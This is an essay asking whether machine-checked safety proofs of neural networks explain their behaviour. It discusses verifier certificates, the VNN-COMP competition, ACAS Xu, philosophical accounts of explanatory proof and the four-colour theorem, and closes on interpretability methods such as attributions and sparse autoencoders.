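# Whether a machine-checked safety proof counts as an explanation of AI behaviour

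## What does a machine-checked safety proof of an AI system contain?

A machine-checked safety proof is a mathematical argument that an AI system, or a mathematical model of it, meets a stated requirement, written in enough detail for a computer program to check every step. The method comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science that grew out of engineers' efforts to rule out faults in circuits and ordinary software for all inputs, not only those they had tried. Researchers now apply it to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI. A proof about a network can cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by less than a set amount at each pixel.

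An explanation serves a different purpose, which is to show why a system behaves as it does to someone who needs to know, such as a person whose loan application a bank turned down, an inspector, or an engineer looking for a fault. In mathematics a good proof often serves both purposes, so it is natural to hope that a safety proof will too. Whether it does depends first on its contents, which are rather unlike those of school proofs.

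The system is whatever the proof is about, which in the simplest case is one trained network. The specification is a precise statement of the property the system must have. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, one for each possible advisory. A specification for ACAS Xu sets a range for each input and a condition that the scores must meet for all combinations of inputs within those ranges.

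A verifier is a program that searches for either a proof that the specification holds or a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. Most verifiers combine a description of the network with the negation of the desired property, then look for an input that satisfies both. Any such input is a counterexample, and the literature labels this outcome SAT, for satisfiable. If no such input exists, the property holds, and the outcome is UNSAT, for unsatisfiable. Verifiers often run out of time before reaching either outcome.

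Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but no such test can confirm a verdict that no counterexample exists. Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own, so that verdict may be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, lists 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem by extending Marabou, an established verifier, to also output a proof certificate. A separate program, the proof checker, can use the data in the certificate to confirm the verdict without repeating the search. On the ACAS Xu networks, the certificates added 5.7% to the verifier's running time on average.

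### What a successful check leaves to trust

Once a sound checker accepts a certificate, bugs in the verifier no longer matter to the verdict. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifying the verifier is usually hopeless, and that if the verifier produces proofs, only the checker needs to be verified. People still have to trust the specification, the mathematical encoding of the system, and the checker itself.

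Specifications can be much narrower than the concern behind them. One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, draws on a legal duty that a chatbot must say it is not human when a user asks. The network in the proof only classifies sentences. A language model first turns each sentence, along with automatic rewordings of it, into lists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them. The specification requires the network to classify every point in that box correctly. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or what the chatbot then replies.

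The encoding can also fail to match the running program. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes in floating point, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. Earlier editions of the competition allowed small numerical discrepancies in counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove a property, another could refute it within the tolerance, and both would count as right. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and stopped granting tolerance on the inputs. This makes the verdicts reproducible, though they concede that it does not settle cases at the edge of a property. When engineers prove something about an abstract model, which is a simplified description of the real system, they also have to assume that the model matches the system.

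The first checker for Marabou's certificates was itself a C++ program that used floating point. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. The new checker was about 150 times slower than the original but finished every example they tried in under 40 minutes. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), the same group proved the checker's central arithmetic step correct. They have also proved some properties of the surrounding code but left full certification for later, so a user still relies on the unproved code and on Imandra.

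### Which systems such proofs reach

Verifiers have become good at small networks. In the main track of the 2026 competition, thirteen tools faced 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training normally sets) to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. That upper figure somewhat overstates what verifiers can handle, since VGG-16 accounted for only 18 problems, some of which let only a single pixel vary. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, which also included VGG-16. The networks most closely related to language models were two small vision transformers, each with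 fewer than 80,000 parameters. The benchmark's makers cut down the layers because full-sized ones would have been too hard to verify.

The competition does not require tools to back their verdicts with certificates, though Ladner and colleagues call such a rule a longer-term goal. The rule would be useful because nobody would then need to trust the tools' code. Two researchers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write the tool that came second. According to *PICID* (2025), which presents a newer proof-producing method, only a handful of verifiers output proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) used every competition benchmark that the proof-producing verifier Marabou could reasonably handle. There were four, and the image classifier used from one of them had seven layers of 250 neurons.

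Verifiers have not handled any frontier language model. One reason, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), is that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box must in the worst case try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. To avoid trying every prompt, a proof needs a set of inputs with some structure it can use.

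Recent work covers parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guarantees about attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, in the model's first two layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) analyses GPT-2 and several other small open models one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a short symbolic program and proves properties of the altered model over 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this result does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

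### From a network to a proof tree

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the sum, b, through an activation function to produce an output, f. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, so f = max(b, 0). The weighted sums are linear equations, and a standard technique called linear programming can decide whether a set of linear equations and bounds has a solution. A ReLU is not linear overall, but it is linear in each of two cases. The neuron is either active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

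The verifier first ignores the ReLU rule and runs a linear solver on the equations and bounds alone. If they have no solution, there is no counterexample and the search ends. If the solver finds a solution that also obeys the ReLU rule, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks a neuron, splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case, and repeats the process on each. The splits form a tree, and if every branch ends in a case with no solution, no counterexample exists.

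Isac and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons, where b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁, and the output is y = f₂. The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. To check whether y can fall between 0.25 and 0.5, the verifier splits on neuron 1.

- If neuron 1 is inactive, b₁ is at most 0. But x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If neuron 1 is active, the linear solver finds no contradiction yet, and the verifier splits again, on neuron 2.
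  - If neuron 2 is inactive, f₂ is 0. But f₂ equals y, which is at least 0.25.
  - If neuron 2 is active, b₂ is at least 0. But b₂ = −2f₁ = −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

The certificate is a copy of this tree with evidence at each leaf. In the middle case the evidence is just the name of the variable whose bounds clash. In the other two it is a list of multipliers, one for each equation, and the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the linear constraints contradict each other. Write the equations as A·V = 0, where V lists the variables, and let each variable vᵢ have a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. The equations and bounds have no common solution exactly when some vector of multipliers w combines the equations into a single one, c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0, whose left side the bounds force below zero:

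(sum of cᵢuᵢ over all positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢlᵢ over all negative cᵢ) < 0.

At the last leaf above, the stored vector is [−2 1 0 −2 0]. It combines the equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Within the leaf's bounds, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, but any real run of the network makes it zero, so no run can satisfy those bounds.

The verifier finds w, and the checker only has to multiply, add and check the sign of the result. The checker also tests that the two branches at every split are the active and inactive cases of the same ReLU, so that together they cover every case.

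Each split can double the tree. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every instance as networks grow. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Verifiers therefore avoid splits where they can by deriving intermediate results called bound-tightening lemmas. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5. Each lemma goes into the certificate with its own multipliers, and certificates can become very large.

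### One network, two certificates

A slightly bigger toy network, from Isac and colleagues' 2025 paper, shows what these vectors do and do not convey. It adds a third neuron to the network above:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁, b₃ = f₁, y = f₂ + 2f₃, with fᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ).

Both inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the claim is that y is always greater than −1. The verifier adds the opposite, y ≤ −1, as a constraint and searches for a contradiction. The linear part of the problem has seven equations. In the last three, aᵢ is a neuron's output minus its input, which is never negative. The right-hand columns give the multipliers for the paper's certificate and for a simpler one that also works.

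| Row | Equation | Certificate in the paper | Simpler certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2f₁ + b₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | f₁ − b₃ = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 5–7 | fᵢ − bᵢ − aᵢ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof in the paper needs no case splits, but it begins with two lemmas. Since b₂ = −2f₁ and f₁ is never negative, b₂ is at most 0, so neuron 2 is inactive and f₂ = 0. For the other lemma, row 4 gives f₃ = y/2 − f₂/2, which is at most −0.5 under the assumption about y. A neuron whose output cannot be positive is inactive, and so b₃ ≤ 0. Then comes the vector [0 0 −1 −2 0 0 0], which yields

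−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0.

The terms in f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at most 0, b₃ is at most 0 by the second lemma, and 2y is at most −2. The left side is therefore at most −2, and the checker accepts.

The vector [0 0 0 −1 0 0 0] does the same job without either lemma. It takes row 4 alone, with its sign reversed:

y − f₂ − 2f₃ = 0.

With y at most −1 and f₂ and f₃ at least 0, the left side is at most −1. In words, y is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it cannot be negative. A person would give this reason, and Isac and colleagues give it in one sentence when they introduce the example. Their longer proof also contains it. The multipliers behind the second lemma are half of the simpler vector, and the bound they produce, f₃ ≤ −0.5, already contradicts the fact that a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The worked proof continues to b₃ without using this contradiction.

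The simpler certificate also shows how far the result extends. It uses no bound on x₁ or x₂, so the claim holds for every pair of inputs, not only those between 1 and 2, and would still hold after any change to the weights in the earlier layers. The longer vector can give the opposite impression. Isac and colleagues use it to demonstrate a method for trimming proofs, and show that both lemmas can be removed if the proof relies on the bound b₃ ≤ 1, because the left side is then still at most −1. But that bound holds only because two numbers between 1 and 2 differ by at most 1. If the inputs run from 0 to 10, b₃ can reach 10, the left side is no longer certain to be negative, and the trimmed certificate fails, even though the property still holds. Someone who read the trimmed proof as an account of the network would wrongly conclude that the input range matters.

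A checker accepts all of these versions because each proves that the property holds. Only the simpler certificate comes close to explaining why it holds, and only for a reader who can turn "−1 times row 4" into a remark about sums. Neither certificate explains why the network gave a particular output. The network returns 2 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, and 0 when those values are swapped, because it computes twice the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if there is no excess. Neuron 1 takes the difference, neuron 3 passes it on, the last weight doubles it, and neuron 2 contributes nothing on any input. Both certificates leave out the inputs, which occur only in row 1, because they multiply that row by zero.

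## Does proving that a property holds show why it holds?

Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts. Both are logically sound, but only the second kind explains its conclusion. Philosophers have since proposed several accounts of the difference, and these lead to conflicting answers about whether safety proofs are explanations.

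A standard specification for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks requires the advisory "strong right" whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Suppose a verifier has proved that one network meets this specification, and the certificate is a tree with several thousand leaves, each with its own list of multipliers. Does the certificate show why the network advises a right turn in these encounters?

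### Explanation as derivation

The best case for answering yes comes from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). For them, explaining something means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The tube therefore warms and widens first, so the mercury sinks. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands and rises.

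Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The fact being explained must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable by observation, and be true. A prediction must meet the same conditions and differs only in being made before the event. Regularities can be explained too. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for instance, follows from Newton's more general laws plus the mass and radius of the Earth.

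The certificate meets these standards well. The property is a regularity, since it covers every encounter within the stated ranges, and the certificate derives it from equations that describe the network on all inputs. The checker has confirmed each step, and the premises are true if the encoding matches the network. The testability requirement fits less easily, because the theorem is about a mathematical function and becomes an empirical claim only when applied to what the network does on an aircraft's computer. Hempel and Oppenheim complain that everyday explanations, such as blaming a burst tyre for a car's overturning, leave out the laws and most of the conditions, whereas a certificate includes them all.

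The usual counterexample to this account is a flagpole. When the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 20 metres. One can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. But one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and the same law. This second derivation meets all four conditions, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, which is because somebody built it to that height. Many philosophers, following Wesley Salmon, concluded that explanations must give information about causes.

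A network also computes in one direction, with each layer's values calculated from those of the layer before. A certificate need not follow that order. It argues by contradiction, so some of its steps run from the output back towards the input, as when a bound-tightening lemma uses a neuron's output to limit its input. The inference is sound, but it reasons from effect to cause, like working out a pole's height from its shadow. Proclus denied in the fifth century that proofs by contradiction give the reason for their conclusions. The objection does not apply to every step, because verifiers also carry bounds forward from the inputs, but a reader cannot assume that the proof follows the order of the computation.

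Deriving a regularity from a more general statement does not always explain it. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from the statement "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law are both true", which is more general than either, but nobody learns anything about planets from that derivation. The full set of a network's equations is a little like this statement, because it implies every truth about the network's outputs. Deriving one of those truths from the whole set therefore does not by itself identify what was responsible for it.

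### Explanatory proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already accept, because they want to know why the theorems are true. Appealing to causes doesn't help in pure mathematics, so what do explanatory proofs have that other proofs lack?

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property", one that singles out an object within a family of similar objects. If we replace the object with another from the family, the proof should change into a proof of a corresponding theorem. One proof that √2 is irrational works this way. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every prime appears an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². That is impossible, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. The same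 argument works for √3 and √5. It breaks down for √4, where the extra factor contributes two 2s instead of one, and √4 is indeed rational. So the reader finds out what it is about the number 2 that matters. (This is also a proof by contradiction, which suggests that Proclus was too strict.)

The ACAS Xu certificate fails Steiner's test. A verifier calculates its multipliers for one set of weights. If engineers retrain the network, they have to run the verifier again, and comparing the two certificates is unlikely to show what the networks have in common. The one-line certificate for the toy network comes closer to passing, since it works only because the output weights are positive.

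Steiner's account has well-known problems. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on the context. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu later found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that does not fit Steiner's criterion. Few philosophers now accept the theory, according to *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, though most still share his assumption that explanations in mathematics are proofs.

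*The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs* (2015) describes Philip Kitcher's 1989 approach as global and Steiner's as local. Kitcher judges a whole body of arguments together. An argument is explanatory if it belongs to the collection that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, one pattern (listing the forces, applying the law of motion and solving) accounts for orbits, tides and the paths of cannonballs.

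A verifier's proofs do surprisingly well by this criterion, because the verifier uses one pattern of proof for every property it can prove of any ReLU network. It splits on neurons, combines equations and reaches a contradiction. I think the fact that such proofs do well counts against the criterion, and algebra has a similar case.

Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's account in 2008 on three methods of proving theorems about real closed fields, number systems that share the elementary algebra of the real numbers. The account's ranking of the methods conflicted with the judgement of mathematicians who use them. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel, for example, refused to prove results for the real numbers alone and then transfer them to other fields by a general principle. Brumfiel wrote that such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it" outside the special case of the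 real numbers. Kitcher has a partial defence, because his account also requires argument patterns to be stringent, meaning that they tightly restrict the arguments that fit them. A pattern that allows whatever multipliers a search program finds may not be stringent enough.

In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, Lange describes an explanatory proof as one that shows why a theorem holds, as well as proving that it does. Lange doubts that one criterion fits every case, but thinks a proof often explains a theorem by tracing a striking feature of it, such as a symmetry, to a similar feature in the set-up. For example, the equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, where i is a square root of −1. D'Alembert proved that the non-real solutions of any polynomial equation with real coefficients come in pairs like this. Algebraic manipulation can prove the theorem, but it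 leaves the pairing looking like a coincidence. For Lange, the solutions pair up because the rules of complex arithmetic stay the same when i and −i are swapped. The swap doesn't change an equation with real coefficients, so it must turn each non-real solution into another solution. Otávio Bueno and his co-author Vivanco object that it is unclear why this feature counts as a symmetry.

Suppose the ACAS Xu network also advises a strong left turn when the other aircraft approaches from the right. A second certificate could prove this, but two unrelated sets of multipliers would not show why the two behaviours match. If the designers had built the network so that mirrored inputs always produce mirrored scores, each property would follow from the other by a short argument, which would explain the match.

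Lange has also argued that proofs by induction do not explain. This matters for safety proofs about systems that run over time, which often rely on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. An ordinary induction proves a claim for the number 1 and shows that it carries over from each number to the next. One could instead prove the claim for 5 and work upwards and downwards from there. If both proofs were explanatory, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5 and vice versa, which is circular. Alan Baker replies that the two proofs are not equally explanatory. His reply is quite plausible for a running system, because each state arises from the one before.

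Disagreements like these strengthen the suspicion that calling a proof "explanatory" only means that a reader finds it enlightening. The blog post *explanations of mathematical explanation* gives a picture proof that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4, rows of one, two, three and four dots form a triangle. Two copies of the triangle make a 4-by-5 rectangle, so each triangle has half of the rectangle's 20 dots. The picture seems to explain the formula better than more abstract arguments do, although it is no more general.

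Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos developed this idea into a theory in 2019. On their view, an explanation is whatever produces understanding, and a proof is more likely to do so if it draws attention to the important part, organises the information well and does not overload the reader's working memory. A proof made up of several thousand lists of multipliers would overload any reader's memory. But feeling enlightened is not a sufficient test, since the trimmed certificate for the toy network could leave a careful reader confident that the input range matters when it does not. A sceptic who appeals only to how a proof strikes the reader cannot answer this objection, but Inglis and Mejía-Ramos can, because they adopt an account of understanding that ties it to knowledge.

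### The four-colour theorem

The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem is of the same general kind as a verifier's proof. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by supposing that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. That map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. Each arrangement is reducible, meaning that a four-colouring of a smaller map always leads to a four-colouring of the whole map, which contradicts the assumption. Alfred Kempe had thought in 1879 that a handful of cases would be enough, and nobody found his mistake for ten years. Appel and Haken's list had 1,482 arrangements, which they checked by computer.

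In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result meant changing the concept of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument. Tymoczko gave three criteria for a proof:

- It is convincing, so that it persuades mathematicians of its conclusion.
- It is surveyable, so that a person can go through it and check it.
- It is formalisable, so that one could write it out as steps in a formal logic.

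The four-colour proof is convincing and can be formalised, but no one could read through and check the computer's part of it in a lifetime. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was an experiment, and that mathematicians know the theorem partly from empirical evidence.

Paul Teller replied that this confuses a proof with the checking of a proof. An argument may still be a proof in the ordinary sense even if it is too hard for a particular person to follow, or if only a computer can follow it. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, likewise separates whether something is a proof from whether we can recognise it as one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation by computer is partly empirical but pointed out that calculation by hand is too. Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko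 about how we know the theorem, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

Teller and Womack seem right about the status of the proof, and their point also applies to safety certificates. But if something can be a proof even if nobody can follow it, being a proof is not enough to make it an explanation for a human reader.

Secco and Pereira also notice that Tymoczko used "survey" both for taking in a proof as a whole and for checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler between local surveyability, the ability to check every step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are sufficient. The ACAS Xu certificate is too long for anyone to survey locally, but it is easy to survey globally, because the branches cover every case and the multipliers rule out each one. Someone who grasps this knows why the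 certificate is a proof, but the same reasoning would apply to a certificate for any other network.

Swart argued that if the four-colour proof does not explain its theorem, then neither does any other proof by exhaustion, even one with few enough cases to check in one's head. Other mathematicians were less satisfied with what the proof had taught them. Robin Thomas helped produce a simpler computer-assisted proof in the 1990s, but later wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem "is not yet fully understood".

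The *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) proposed a remedy of using the computer more, with the goal of a single run of a program that someone had proved correct. Georges Gonthier finished a proof along these lines in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. He started from a version of the proof with 633 configurations, the largest of which require about 20 million cases each. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that a general theorem establishes that the case-checking program is correct, so the proof for any one configuration needs only a few lines to apply the theorem and run the program.

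Gonthier found new mathematics along the way, including what seems to be a new definition of planar maps, and describes formal proof as a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works". This is good evidence that machine-checked proofs can lead to understanding. But the understanding came from stating and proving general lemmas, and the proof still relies on checking 20 million cases. When a verifier generates a certificate automatically, nobody has to state or prove such lemmas.

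### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Cryptographers have designed proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, that convey nothing except that a claim is true. Map colouring is a standard example. Some maps need only three colours, but finding a three-colouring can be very hard. Suppose a prover has a three-colouring of a large map and wants to convince a checker that they have it without revealing it.

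The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red regions might become blue, and puts each region's new colour in a sealed envelope. The checker chooses two neighbouring regions, and the prover opens those two envelopes. If the colours differ, they repeat this with a new shuffle. A prover without a valid colouring must have at least one bad pair of neighbours. On a map with m neighbouring pairs, each round therefore has at least a 1/m chance of exposing this, and the prover's chance of surviving 20m rounds is at most about two in a billion. The checker has only seen random pairs of different colours, and could have made those up alone. In practice, encryption replaces the envelopes.

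Aaronson notes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that cryptocurrencies such as Zcash use zero-knowledge proofs, but mathematicians don't use them in research. A developer could in principle use one to show that it holds a valid safety certificate for a network, because checking a certificate is an ordinary computation. A regulator would be convinced without seeing any of the certificate or learning anything about why the network is safe.

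This is overwhelming evidence rather than proof in the mathematician's sense, since a small chance of error remains, but that does not support the view that a proof explains by convincing. An ordinary certificate contains more information, such as which neurons stay inactive in which cases. If it explains anything, it does so through that information.

### Short programs and long forecasts

In *Explanation*, the logician Gilles Dowek (2023) tries to define what an explanation adds to a proof. He begins with a bank that owes a customer a reason because its computer refused a loan, then turns to arithmetic. Long multiplication proves that 7,678 × 3,706 = 28,454,668, and there is nothing more to explain. But 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444 calls for an explanation, which is that 36 is 9 × 4, and 12,345,679 × 9 is 111,111,111. Multiplying 111,111,111 by any digit n gives a row of nine n's, and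 the original equation is the case n = 4.

Dowek concludes that an explanation proves a general statement without going through the cases, then applies it to the case in hand. Multiplying out the nine products separately would prove the same general statement but would not be an explanation. The four-colour proof has the same defect because it checks its 1,482 maps one at a time. Dowek treats this as a matter of degree, which is a reasonable answer to Swart. A proof with two cases can still explain, one with twelve explains less, and there need not be a sharp cutoff anywhere before 1,482.

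In modern logic, a proof of a general statement is an algorithm that takes any particular case and returns a proof for it. Dowek therefore defines an explanation more broadly, as an algorithm and an input from which it produces a proof of the statement. For example, if a book arrives in the post, the book proves that a book has arrived. The explanation is the bookshop, which is the algorithm that turns orders into deliveries, together with yesterday's order, which is the input.

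This leads to what Dowek calls the weather forecast paradox. A forecast of 19°C in Tokyo comes from running an algorithm on sensor data, so the algorithm and data should explain the forecast, but they don't show anyone why it is 19 and not 18. (The example is also a problem for Hempel and Oppenheim's view that predictions and explanations differ only in timing.) Dowek's solution is that the program is too large and runs too long for anyone to follow, so the definition of explanation has to require a small, fast algorithm. The shorter the program and the faster it runs, the deeper the explanation.

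By Dowek's standards, the ACAS Xu certificate is a poor explanation, though better than a list of tested inputs. It proves a general statement, and each leaf covers infinitely many inputs in a generic way, but there are thousands of leaves. Running the network once takes about 13,000 multiplications, far fewer than checking the certificate takes. If only size and speed counted, that calculation would explain a single advisory better than the theorem does. Dowek would presumably group the calculation with the multiplication of two arbitrary numbers, because it has no general statement behind it. So generality has to count as well as brevity, and Dowek gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

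### Hypothesis and evidence

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (December 2025), Merry, Riddle and Warren propose splitting an explanation into a hypothesis, which is a claim about what a model or part of it does, and evidence that the claim is true. This way, one object doesn't have to be both general and readable. For example, a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart without being able to read the clinical trials, which a pharmacologist can check. The audience must be able to understand the hypothesis and must accept the kind of evidence given for it.

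Evidence about a model can come from mathematical proof or from experiments on the model. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a medical model produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. If that part computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive, its derivative is 2β₁(age − 50), which is zero at 50, and its second derivative is 2β₁, which is positive. So the curve has its minimum at 50. This is evidence only about the model, and the curve may be quite wrong about actual patients.

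On this account, the ACAS Xu certificate is evidence, and the theorem it proves can be the hypothesis. The theorem is that the network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. A pilot could understand the theorem and leave the certificate to a checker. The theorem would also explain a single advisory, as a bank's lending rule explains why it refused a loan. But it does not explain why the network follows the rule. That requires hypotheses about the network's parts. A lemma that a certain neuron never becomes active in these encounters would be a start, and the certificate could prove it.

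Merry and colleagues go too far when they write that a mathematical derivation shows why a claim must be true. This holds for the U-shaped curve, where two lines of calculus make the reason plain, but a list of multipliers is also a mathematical derivation, and it doesn't show why. They are more careful about how parts combine. In a regression model with 10,000 features, each feature's contribution is easy to state and the contributions do add up, but this gives most readers no useful picture of the whole. Their main worked example is PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They describe its 12 predictors one by one, combine them into four clinical groups, then explain how the groups add up to a risk.

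In a dense neural network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so the layout does not show which groups of connections do something a person could describe. Merry and colleagues consider a network with four inputs and 33 neurons, whose 336 connections form about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets. That number exaggerates the difficulty of finding these groups, since nobody needs to try the subsets one at a time. But a verifier does not search for the groups at all. It can test a hypothesis about them only after someone has written it as a specification.

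## What do interpretability methods explain, and how are their explanations checked?

Interpretability researchers search for groups of neurons whose function a person could describe. Their results range from scores that rank a network's inputs to paragraphs of English about what a language model represents at a single word. Much of this work is mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a trained network's internal computation into parts and steps that a person can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a strange science. Researchers know every weight in the network and can repeat any experiment exactly, but knowing each part does not tell them what the parts do together, so they have to study the network as naturalists study an animal.

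### Scores and circuits

A feature attribution scores each input's contribution to one output. A simple method multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. The three-neuron network from earlier computes y = 2·max(x₁ − x₂, 0). When x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, the output rises by 2 for each unit added to x₁ and falls by 2 for each unit added to x₂. The scores are therefore 2 × 2 = 4 and −2 × 1 = −2, which add up to the output, 2. They show that x₁ raises the output and x₂ lowers it, which neither certificate for this network revealed. But the scores apply only to these input values. If the two values are swapped, the output and both scores are 0, which could suggest that neither input matters.

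Researchers often test attributions by ablation: they remove an input and see how the output changes. A network can't run with an input missing, so they have to substitute another value, and their choice affects the result. Setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 2 to 4, as its score predicts, but setting it to 1.5 lowers the output to 1.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. In the toy network, neurons 1 and 3 form a circuit for the whole computation because neuron 2 contributes nothing. Researchers usually can't see this by inspection in larger networks, so they test a proposed circuit by patching, which means fixing everything outside it at zero or at its average value. They then run the patched network on a sample of inputs and accept the circuit if the outputs stay close to those of the full network.

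An attribution graph has a narrower scope, covering one completion by a language model. It uses rates of change to estimate how strongly each of the model's internal features affected that completion.

### Features and translations into text

The features in these graphs come from sparse autoencoders. At each token, a layer of a language model produces an activation, a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person or another model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "chocolate in recipes". The label is a claim about every input on which the feature is active. Researchers can test whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to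 its activations, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label suggests. A dictionary can contain millions of features, so the software in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write and score the labels.

Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons, which requires no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons in open models could be used to steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

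The newest kind of result is a translation of an activation into ordinary text. Earlier decoders, such as the one in *LatentQA*, answer questions about an activation, and a question can prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid questions by training two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

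1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average).

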